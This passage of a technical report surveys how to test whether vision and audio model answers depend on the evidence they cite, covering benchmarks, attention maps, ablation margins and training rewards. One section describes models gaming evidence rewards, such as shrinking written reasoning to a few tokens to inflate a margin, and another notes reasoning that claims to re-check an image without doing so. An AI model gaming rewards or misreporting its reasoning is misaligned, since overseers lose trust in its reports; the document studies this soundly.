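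Benchmarks that ask for evidence usually measure whether it is accurate. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EvaOmni*, wrote 1,027 questions about 392 videos, designed so that each requires both sound and picture. Experts marked the intervals that support each answer, and 24 models had to return an answer with audio and visual intervals of their own. For seven models, Hu and colleagues report how often the answer was right and how often the evidence was well placed, meaning an IoU of at least 0.5 for both sound and picture. Five of them, as percentages of all questions, were:

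| Model | Right answer, well-placed evidence | Right answer, badly placed | Wrong answer, well placed | Wrong answer, badly placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 41.8 | 38.2 | 5.8 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.4 | 38.9 | 7.2 | 21.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 21.5 | 35.3 | 8.3 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.2 | 31.3 | 8.8 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 11.8 | 46.5 | 4.4 | 37.3 |

Across all seven models, 48.1% to 79.9% of correct answers failed the placement criterion. Of the well-placed evidence, 12.2% to 32.6% came with a wrong answer.

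Many of the failures are probably errors about where the evidence starts and ends. Hu and colleagues also report a lenient score that gives credit for any overlap with a marked segment. Dividing Gemini 3.7 Flash's scores by its accuracy shows that, when it answered correctly, its intervals overlapped 89% of the marked segments on average. Yet the average IoU in whichever of sound or picture it placed worse was only 0.44. It usually cited roughly the right place with the wrong boundaries. (The lenient score would also reward citing the entire video, so 89% is flattering.)

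None of these figures measures faithfulness. Removing the picture lowered MiMo-V2.5's accuracy from 56.8% to 30.0%, and removing the sound lowered it to 26.8%, so its answers depended on both. But removing a whole modality can't show whether they depended on the cited intervals. When a model answers correctly but marks the evidence badly, it may have used the marked evidence, used something else in the video, or guessed. Hu and colleagues suggest that partial evidence may help models eliminate wrong options, but acknowledge that their results don't establish this.

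*EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires models to describe each piece of evidence and give its time. Its 11,838 questions about 2,067 videos have no answer options. The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the marked evidence, which this report calls accuracy. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 46% on its answers, with half credit for partly correct ones, and 10.6 out of 100 on its evidence. Three people who answered a sample of 200 questions averaged 71% on answers and 56.3 on evidence.

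The evidence score is sensitive to wording. When the required similarity between descriptions rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and the timing requirement stayed the same, the human score fell from 84.6 to 47.7. A model with a low score may therefore have found the right event but described it differently.

A model can also depend on a video without citing it well. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 3.3 on evidence, but its answer score fell from 28.0% to 4.4% without the video and to 2.0% with a mismatched one. These drops are good evidence that its answers needed the right video, even though its citations rarely matched the marked evidence.

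### Written justifications

Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *SEABED*, examined the reasons that models give in words. Their benchmark has 5,404 questions about Indonesian, Thai and Malay speech. For a tenth of them, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the stated reasoning of three models with the transcript and other reference data, and gave each response one of four labels:

- grounded: the reasoning cites specific audible content that supports the answer;
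- partial: it cites some real evidence but adds unsupported leaps;
- ungrounded: it is generic, eliminates options or restates the answer, without evidence from the audio;
- contradictory: it points to a different answer from the one given.

The label "grounded" describes the text of the justification, not what the answer depended on. Among correct answers, the reasoning was grounded in 75.7%, partially grounded in 9.2%, and ungrounded or contradictory in 15.1%. The last share was 8.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 15.0% for GPT-Audio 1.5, and 26.1% for MERaLiON-3-10B, an open model built for the region. A single AI auditor assigned the labels, and the researchers checked its work only on a small sample.

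Rajgarhia and colleagues call the 15.1% "lucky guesses", although they state that their labels don't establish whether the audio caused the answer. Another of their experiments suggests that the term is too strong. Of MERaLiON's correct answers about dialects, 77.8% counted as "lucky", yet its accuracy on the dialect questions fell from 18.6% to 4.5% when a transcript replaced the audio. The model may simply have coped badly with transcripts, but it may also have recognised some accents without being able to explain how, as people often do.

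A convincing justification is also weak evidence that a model used the image, since models write detailed descriptions of images they never received. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested whether models that reason before answering check their own words against the image. They took questions the model could answer unaided and inserted one false sentence at the start of its reasoning, such as one giving the wrong colour for a cap. On natural photographs, ten open models recovered and answered correctly only 50% of the time on average, compared with 94% after a neutral sentence. When a text passage replaced the image, they recovered 86% of the time.

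The written reasoning clearly affected these answers, but it often replaced the image as their basis instead of reporting what the image showed. If a model makes a false observation early in its reasoning, its answer may depend more on that observation than on the region or timestamp it cites.

The reasoning is also an incomplete record. In a sample of 3,000 responses, more than half of the recoveries used the true fact without mentioning the false one. Across the full experiment, the reasoning settled on the false answer in 2,914 responses, but the final answer was still correct in 742 of them. Lyu and colleagues also describe VisualSwap, an earlier test that switched the image partway through the reasoning. Models wrote that they were looking again but did not update their conclusions. Inserted errors may differ from a model's own, but these results show that a model's statement that it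 is looking at the image again doesn't prove that it did.

### Attention maps

An attention map shows how much weight the model gives each part of the input at a particular step. Information that gets a lot of weight at one step can have little effect on the answer, and information can also reach the answer by other routes. An attention map therefore doesn't establish what the answer used, even though it comes from inside the model and seems more direct than a written explanation.

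Lyu and colleagues found that models often attended to the right object even when they adopted the false statement about it. MiMo-VL-7B's attention was 3.9 times as dense on the object as on the rest of the picture when it adopted the false statement, and 3.8 times when it recovered. For InternVL3.5-8B, the ratios were 1.5 and 3.1, so attention can give some indication of the outcome. Strengthening attention to the image changed these two models' recovery rates by at most 4.7 points. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports the same pattern in ordinary wrong answers, where the deeper layers focused on the right evidence. In *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), attention sometimes fell on the right region while the written reasoning gave the object the wrong attribute.

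In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) used causal tracing, which disturbs a model's input and measures which internal values influence the result. They found that the visual tokens with the most influence on the answer were often outside the target region, though the encoder may have mixed information about the target into those tokens.

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.001 between the structure of the attention map and a correct answer across 3,090 items, with an interval from −0.034 to 0.036. A sharply focused map was therefore no indication that the answer was right. The models still needed information from the patches they attended to most, since masking the top 30% lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points.

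Some attention maps do mark what the answers depend on. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) compared masking the regions its system attended to most with masking the same number of random regions. Accuracy on V* Bench, which tests small details in large pictures, fell from 83.8% to 36.5% with the attended regions masked and to 77.7% with the random ones masked. This ablation is strong evidence that the system's map marks regions its answers depend on.

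Jeong, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) rely more heavily on attention in *Listen First, Then Answer*. They trained audio models to cite timestamps in their reasoning and report that average attention to audio rose from 0.075 to 0.103, an effect they describe as "grounding is listening". The rise is compatible with greater dependence on the recording, but silencing the cited seconds would test that dependence much better.

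### Why citations are still useful

A citation makes an answer easier to check. Someone told that "a dog barks at four seconds" can play a second or two instead of the entire recording, and if there is no bark, they know something is wrong. Software can do part of this checking for speech. Jeong and colleagues measured how similar each timestamped explanation was to an automatic transcript of the cited segment, and their trained model scored 0.56, compared with 0.27 for the original model.

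Accurate citations are also a modest sign of a correct answer. In *EvaOmni*, the seven models' accuracy was 15 to 25 percentage points higher when their evidence was well placed than when it was not, as calculated from the four categories in the table. Part of this difference may be because easy questions have evidence that is easy to find.

A cited region or timestamp gives testers a segment to remove, so they don't need an annotator to choose one. The model cites the segment before anyone measures a drop in score, which avoids the circularity of searching for the patches whose removal lowers the score most. But the model may cite the wrong segment. A small margin then shows that the citation was not faithful, but the answer may still depend on evidence elsewhere in the input.

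### Testing a model's own citation

The full test combines a check of accuracy with an ablation:

1. Ask for an answer and its evidence on the original input, and save both. Set aside citations that cover the whole input, since they leave no room for a placebo.
2. Have a person or an independent detector check whether the cited place contains what the model reported.
3. Remove the cited place and ask again, with the model writing its reasoning afresh.
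4. Do the same with a matched placebo that doesn't overlap the citation and, for video, lies on the same frames. Add a second placebo on another object or sound if possible.
5. Compare the two results over many questions, as flip rates or as drops in log-probability.
6. If the difference is small, remove the cited thing everywhere it occurs, with a new placebo of matching size, and run the question with no input.

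The two checks together give four possible results:

| | Removing the cited place does more harm than the placebo | It does no more harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Citation accurate** | The answer depends on the evidence the model cited | The evidence is there, but the answer can do without this instance of it |
| **Citation inaccurate** | The answer depends on something the model misdescribed | The citation reveals little about the answer |

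Asking a model for evidence can change how well it answers, so measuring its accuracy without the request is also worthwhile. On CLEVRER, one of Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy's models answered 73.9% of items correctly when it wrote chains with citations. Its counterpart, trained on the same questions with bare answers, reached 90.6%. Testing the first model's citations would not show what the second model's answers depend on.

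## What training does to evidence dependence

Training usually gives a correct answer the same reward whether or not the answer depended on the evidence. A model can therefore become more accurate by making better use of its input, by relying more on the text prior, or by learning how one group of annotators labels things.

### Training for accuracy

Jin and colleagues tested six versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to state when an event happens in a video. They trained three of them on Charades-STA, a benchmark for this task. They trained the first by supervised fine-tuning, which makes the annotators' answers more probable. They trained the second by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. An answer scored higher the more its interval overlapped the annotated one. They trained the third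 to give the correct answer a higher probability with clean video than with corrupted video. The other three, TimeZero, Time-R1 and VideoChat-R1, are public models that other groups trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for overlap.

| Training | Accuracy, change from base (points) | Ablation margin, change from base (nats per token) | Follows a moved event, change from base (points) | All-black videos answered (%) |
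|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +9.4 | −0.09 | +7.0 | 78 |
| Reinforcement learning | +13.6 | 0.00 | +8.7 | 32 |
| Preference for clean video | +8.8 | −0.03 | +5.1 | 3 |
| TimeZero | +19.8 | −0.08 | +16.2 | 97 |
| Time-R1 | +12.2 | +0.02 | +15.3 | 80 |
| VideoChat-R1 | +20.1 | +0.05 | +20.8 | 100 |

The base model answered 48.0% of the questions correctly and gave an interval for 12% of all-black videos. Training raised accuracy by 9 to 20 points, but no margin changed by more than 0.23 nats per token, the threshold that Jin and colleagues derived from pairs of seeds. They compared margins on the questions that both the trained model and the base model answered correctly. In the four models they checked, the correct answers that only the trained model gave had about the same margins as the base model's correct answers, so they did not seem to depend more on the evidence.

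Some of the extra accuracy came from answering blind. With every frame black, the fine-tuned model was right on 14% of all questions, compared with 0.7% for the base. This can't explain most of the gain from reinforcement learning, though. Of the answers that only the reinforcement-learning model got right, 4.5% stayed correct on a black video. With just the event's frames masked, 24% stayed correct, compared with 88% when the same number of other frames were masked. These new answers did use the video, but no more than the base model's correct answers already did. (VideoChat-R1's 100% may be partly due to its prompt, under which no model declined a black video.)

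Another part of the gain came from fitting one set of annotations. A second team had relabelled the benchmark under the name TimeLens, and 870 questions appear word for word in both versions. Jin and colleagues scored the same predictions against each:

| Model | Original labels (% correct) | New labels (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 52.5 | 36.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.2 | 33.1 |
| TimeZero | 71.3 | 36.1 |
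| Time-R1 | 61.6 | 34.0 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 71.1 | 37.8 |

The public models' lead of 9 to 19 points disappears. Much of the difference between the label sets is in interval length. TimeLens-8B, which another group had trained on labels in the new style, scored 41.7% on the full original test. When the researchers kept the centre of each predicted interval but set every length to eight seconds, its score rose to 67.8% without any change to the model.

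The moved-event test gave the opposite result. The public models' answers followed the event to its new place 15 to 21 points more often than the base model's did. For the three models trained for the study, the increases were smaller and the intervals included zero. So the public models became better at finding events without becoming more dependent on the event's frames.

### Audio and medical models

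Fine-tuning on questions chosen to require the recording gave a more encouraging result. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs*, trained Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni on the 19,480 DCASE questions that Nam had sorted. They measured sensitivity to the audio as accuracy with the right recording minus the average of accuracy with silence and with another question's recording. The last column below follows from the other two:

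| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, change (points) | Sensitivity, change (points) | Accuracy without the right audio, change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, ADQA-Bench | +14.3 | +9.3 | +5.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio, MMAR | +11.3 | +6.9 | +4.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio, MMSU | +11.5 | +6.8 | +4.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio, MMAU | −1.1 | −9.1 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, ADQA-Bench | +12.5 | +4.5 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAR | +11.9 | +6.7 | +5.2 |
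| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMSU | +10.9 | +6.0 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAU | −13.5 | −7.1 | −6.4 |

Sensitivity rose wherever accuracy did. However, between 35% and 64% of each accuracy gain remained when the recording was silent or wrong, so training also strengthened the text prior, even though the questions were chosen to avoid that. On MMAU, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy rose 8 points without the right recording and fell slightly with it.

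This doesn't contradict the video results, because Cho and colleagues removed the whole recording rather than just the evidence. They also had no comparison model trained on ordinary questions, so something other than the choice of questions may have raised the sensitivity.

To find out what training had changed inside the models, Cho and colleagues blocked connections between groups of tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking information from the audio to the answer options did the most damage in the early and middle layers, both before and after training. Blocking information from the options to the final answer made little difference before training but did clear damage in the later layers afterwards. This suggests that training mainly taught the models to act on acoustic information they were already extracting.

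Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested two public medical models that another group had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by rewarding correct answers. One had learned from text-only medical questions and the other from questions with images. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. A follow-up by Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, added a run with no image:

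| Model | Right image (% correct) | Shuffled image (% correct) | Grey image (% correct) | No image (% correct) | Answers that changed when shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.5 | 43.8 | 43.5 | 34.5 | 48.2 |
| Trained on text | 56.3 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| Trained with images | 58.8 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 54.8 | 39.8 |

Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a plain-language account of the study, reports that accuracy rose while grounding fell. The evidence for both is modest. The accuracy gain was 2.3 points, with an interval that includes zero. The share of answers that changed fell from 48.2% to 39.8%, which is more convincing. The interval for that fall is roughly 2 to 15 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. But *Beyond Accuracy* goes too far in concluding that the other 60% of answers ignored the image, since two different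 chest X-rays can both support "no fracture".

Without an image, the model trained with images lost only 4 points while the base model lost 22, which makes the trained model look less dependent on images. With a grey image, however, the two models lost almost the same amount, 12.5 and 13.0 points. The base model may simply have declined to answer more often when there was no image.

The meaning of "shuffled" is also unclear. Zafar and colleagues first describe a shuffled image as a random one from the same benchmark, but the follow-up reports the same figures for the original image cut into patches and rearranged. Rearranged patches keep the image's colours and textures, so they are a weaker test.

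In one example, the models were asked whether a liver was normal, but were given a chest X-ray in place of the abdominal scan. The model trained on text wrote that a chest X-ray is poorly suited to this, then described a normal liver anyway. The model trained with images answered that it couldn't tell. This was the better response, even though that model's answers changed less often on average.

### Choosing better training examples

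If correct answers alone are a poor guide, developers can choose questions for which guessing seldom works. He and colleagues did this with their split of training questions into weak ones, which models can usually answer with silence, and strong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni by supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and varied the questions used at each stage:

| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | MMAU-test-mini (%) | MMAR (%) | MMSU (%) |
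|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, then mixed | 74.2 | 64.9 | 69.2 |
| Weak, then strong | 78.2 | 65.3 | 69.3 |
| Mixed, then strong | 76.4 | 67.0 | 71.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only, all questions | 78.1 | 63.0 | 70.2 |

Reinforcement learning on strong questions raised scores on all three benchmarks. When He and colleagues scored only the questions that require the audio, reinforcement learning on mixed questions added little and could reduce accuracy on MMAR and MMSU, while strong questions produced clear gains. These gains are better evidence of improved listening than the overall scores. Fine-tuning on weak questions first gave the best result on MMAU-test-mini, but models can answer about half of that benchmark's questions when given silence instead of the audio, so the gain there may partly reflect a stronger text prior. He and colleagues also used an expanded version of MMAU-test-mini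 to choose when to stop training, which probably inflates scores on that benchmark.

Liu and colleagues keep the questions and add examples of the model's answers when it can't see the evidence. Their method, EVAN, selects a fifth of the training questions, favouring those where a blank image most reduces the model's support for the correct answer. It then blacks out the most influential half of each picture. The model answers each question using the altered picture, and EVAN picks one of the model's wrong answers at random. Training then makes that answer less likely when the model sees the original picture.

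Such answers can destabilise training, so EVAN drops any that are longer than all of the model's ordinary answers, or that would be less probable than all of them given the original picture. It also limits the penalty on those it keeps. If six of eight ordinary answers are correct, standard scoring gives each correct one +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, but EVAN gives the added wrong answer only −0.58. When Liu and colleagues removed this limit, training became unstable.

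Compared with the same reinforcement learning without the added answers, EVAN raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 50.3% to 51.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 56.5% to 57.9% for the 7B version, and from 71.9% to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. On the 3B model, taking the wrong answers from unaltered pictures gave 50.7%, from pictures with random patches blacked out 50.8%, and from fully black pictures 50.9%. Choosing the right patches therefore seems to account for more than half of the gain, but EVAN beat these alternatives by less than one point. Accuracy is also only indirect evidence that the answers depend more on the image.

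### Rewarding the margin

*Evidence-RL* includes the ablation margin in the reward. For each training question, the model generates a group of answers, and each one goes through the following steps:

1. Score the answer for correctness, here 1 or 0.
2. Calculate the standardised margin *m* for this particular answer.
3. Calculate the reward: correctness × ½[1 + tanh(*m*/0.20)] + 0.10*m*.
4. Compare the reward with those of the other answers in the group, and make the answers with above-average rewards more probable.

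The formula gives these rewards:

| Answer | Margin *m* | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| Correct | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.50 |
| Correct | −0.2 | 0.10 |
| Correct | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| Wrong | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Wrong | −1.0 | −0.10 |

The paper states that correctness remains the dominant influence, which is true for most margins. However, a correct answer with a margin of −0.2 earns no more than a wrong answer with a margin of 1. Item B in the earlier worked examples, which the model answered correctly almost entirely from the text prior, would earn about −0.08 at its standardised margin of −0.76.

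Penalising such answers is partly the intention. When the question about the cement truck came with a blank image, the trained model said it couldn't determine the answer from the image, and the benchmark marked it wrong. The reward separated answers much less well on questions about whether an object is present. In a check with Qwen3-VL-8B, identical answers received different rewards in 90% of groups for counting questions but only 5% for presence questions.

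The training raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 5.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 11.3 for Qwen3.5-9B, and no model scored lower on any benchmark. For Qwen3.5-9B, the paper also trained a version with the same questions and amount of training but a reward for correctness alone:

| Benchmark | Base (%) | Correctness only (%) | With the evidence reward (%) |
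|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 47.2 | 57.9 | 78.1 |
| VLMsAreBlind | 46.4 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| SpatialEval | 52.7 | 40.5 | 54.4 |
| MMMU | 66.2 | 36.0 | 75.7 |
| Average of all nine | 62.5 | 61.2 | 73.8 |

The 12.6-point advantage over correctness-only training is large, but about a third of it comes from MMMU, where the correctness-only model fell 30 points below the base. That drop suggests something went wrong in that run, so the evidence reward may have helped partly by keeping training stable. On VLMsAreBlind, correctness-only training produced nearly the whole gain, though the base score there may be a copying error, since it matches the one listed for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B to two decimal places. The comparison is good evidence that the reward improves accuracy, but it doesn't establish how much of the improvement comes from greater evidence dependence.

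### How a model can game the reward

A model can sometimes earn a reward for evidence dependence without depending more on the evidence. *Evidence-RL* found this when it averaged the margin over all the tokens in the model's written reasoning instead of scoring only the final answer. The model could raise its average by leaving out words with low margins, and its reasoning on counting questions shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens. This model earned higher rewards during training than the standard version, but its average benchmark gain was smaller, 10.6 points instead of 11.3.

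A reward can also train a model to react to one kind of edit and not to others. In the medical follow-up, Zafar and colleagues trained CORAL from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.5 if the answer changed when they replaced the image with a very similar one that had a different correct answer. Accuracy rose by 6.7 points (interval 0.75 to 12.5), although some of the training data came from the benchmarks used for testing. But the reward didn't cover shuffled images, and when the researchers shuffled the image, CORAL changed its answer only 30% of the time, compared with 48% for the base model. Part of this difference may be due to CORAL's short, direct answers, since a model that reasons at length has more chances to change its answer for unrelated reasons.

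The most thorough test comes from Jin and colleagues, who trained models on the margin directly. Their placebo-controlled objective is a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small. Let D_E be the trained model's evidence drop minus the base model's, and D_O the same difference for the placebo drop, both in nats for the whole answer. For each edit, the loss adds three terms:

- evidence term: log(1 + exp(−βD_E))
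- placebo contrast: log(1 + exp(−β(D_E − D_O)))
- placebo bound: the amount by which the trained model's placebo drop, in nats per token, exceeds 1.25 times the base model's plus 0.10, or zero if it doesn't

Here β is usually 0.1. The full loss adds an ordinary supervised loss on the correct interval, weighted by α. The edits are black frames, frames from another video, pixelation, and shifting or shuffling frames in time.

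The evidence term becomes small when removing the evidence lowers support for the answer. A model can achieve this by losing support whenever it detects an edit, wherever the edit is. The placebo contrast prevents that, because it becomes small only if removing the evidence does more harm than removing other frames. An invented example shows why the bound is needed as well. Suppose that an answer has 18 tokens and that the base model's drops are zero:

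| Extra support lost without evidence / under placebo (nats) | Evidence term | Placebo contrast | Placebo bound | Total without bound | Total with bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 20 / 20 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 1.83 |
| 40 / 20 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 1.01 | 0.15 | 1.16 |
| 20 / 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the bound, the loss is lowest for a model that reacts only to removing the evidence, rather than one that reacts strongly to every edit and even more strongly to removing the evidence.

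Jin and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different parts of the loss:

| Training loss | Accuracy, change (points) | Margin, change (nats per token) | Placebo drop (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | +9.4 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| With the evidence term | +6.7 | +0.54 | 1.65 |
| With the evidence term and contrast | −3.8 | +2.05 | 0.49 |
| With all three terms | +4.4 | +1.63 | 0.01 |

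Training with the evidence term alone made the model react to any edit. Removing irrelevant frames produced a placebo drop of 1.65 nats per token, about two thirds of the drop from removing the evidence. The margin still rose by 0.54, well above the threshold of 0.23, so this would have looked like a success from the margin alone. The problem was visible in the placebo drop and in the bounded index, which divides the margin by the size of both drops and fell by 0.34. Adding the contrast raised the margin further but left a placebo drop of 0.49, and the model declined to answer about a fifth of the test questions. With the bound, the placebo drop returned almost to the base model's −0.06.

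### The cost in accuracy

The full objective raised accuracy by 4.4 points, 5 fewer than supervised training on the same 2,400 examples. The weight α controls the trade-off between accuracy and the margin. Raising it from 0.25 to 1 increased the accuracy gain from 2.1 to 6.7 points but reduced the rise in the margin from 2.03 to 1.03.

The effect on accuracy also depends on the starting model. At α = 0.5, accuracy changed by less than a point for TimeZero and Time-R1, whose margins rose by about 1.4. It fell by 2.7 points for VideoChat-R1 and rose by 20.9 for TimeLens-8B. That last gain probably comes mostly from interval length, since setting every interval to eight seconds improved the untrained TimeLens-8B even more.

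Two changes reduced the accuracy tradeoff. Doubling the training examples increased Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy gain to 8.1 points and its margin gain to 2.78. Adding the objective with a small weight to reinforcement learning preserved that method's accuracy gain of about 16 points and raised the margin by about 0.9. This combination seems better when accuracy matters, although it produces less evidence dependence than the objective alone.

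### Tests outside the loss

A model trained to have a large margin will usually have one, so Jin and colleagues also evaluated their models with tests they hadn't used in training.

Under patch scrambling, one of the new edits, margins rose by 1.12 to 1.79 nats per token in the five models tested. They rose only slightly under noise and blur, but in one model, tested on a larger set of questions, even these increases were larger than variation between two seeds could explain. The increases may be smaller under noise and blur partly because these edits leave more of the event visible, but the dependence may also be partly specific to edits like those in training.

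When the researchers switched the question to the other event in the video, the change in the partner contrast reversed sign in ten of the eleven models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TimeZero and Time-R1. In models trained from VideoChat-R1, the change shrank by half to two thirds but kept its sign, so part of their response still depended on where the edit was rather than on the question.

On a second dataset, QVHighlights, training with the objective raised margins by 1.06 to 1.58, while supervised training did not raise them. Accuracy transferred less well than margins. The objective did not improve accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gained 6.8 points from supervised training, and it lowered the other models' accuracy by 1.5 to 4.0 points.

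Newly generated answers also changed as intended. Masking the event's frames reduced the accuracy of the model trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 52.3% to 8.7%, while masking the same number of other frames left its accuracy about the same. Much of the drop occurred because the model declined to answer. When forced to give an interval, it still had the extra loss of 15 points described earlier, compared with 5 points for the model with supervised training.

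Jin and colleagues paired each video with a description from a different video, so no interval was correct and declining was the right response. The base model declined these mismatched questions 12 points more often than matching ones, and the trained model declined them 16 points more often. For Time-R1, the difference grew from 5 points to 39. The model with supervised training declined almost no questions of either kind.

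### Using a margin after training on it

If a model was trained on a margin, that margin is no longer a good measure of the model's evidence dependence when the test uses the same edits. The rise of 1.63 with black frames shows mainly that training achieved its objective. Using this number to rank the model against one trained without the objective would be unfair, because only the first model was trained on the edits used in the test.

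The same calculation can still measure evidence dependence under conditions that were not used in training. The rise under patch scrambling is better evidence than the rise under black frames. The changed questions and generated answers are better still, because they test different predictions about a model that depends on the event. CORAL shows why new conditions are needed, since its answers changed less often under an edit that its reward had not included.

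Anyone testing a model trained this way therefore needs to know which edits, datasets and answer formats the developers used. The tester should use a different edit and different videos, have different people mark the evidence, and report the placebo drop beside the margin. If the developers later add that edit to the training, the tester will need a new one.
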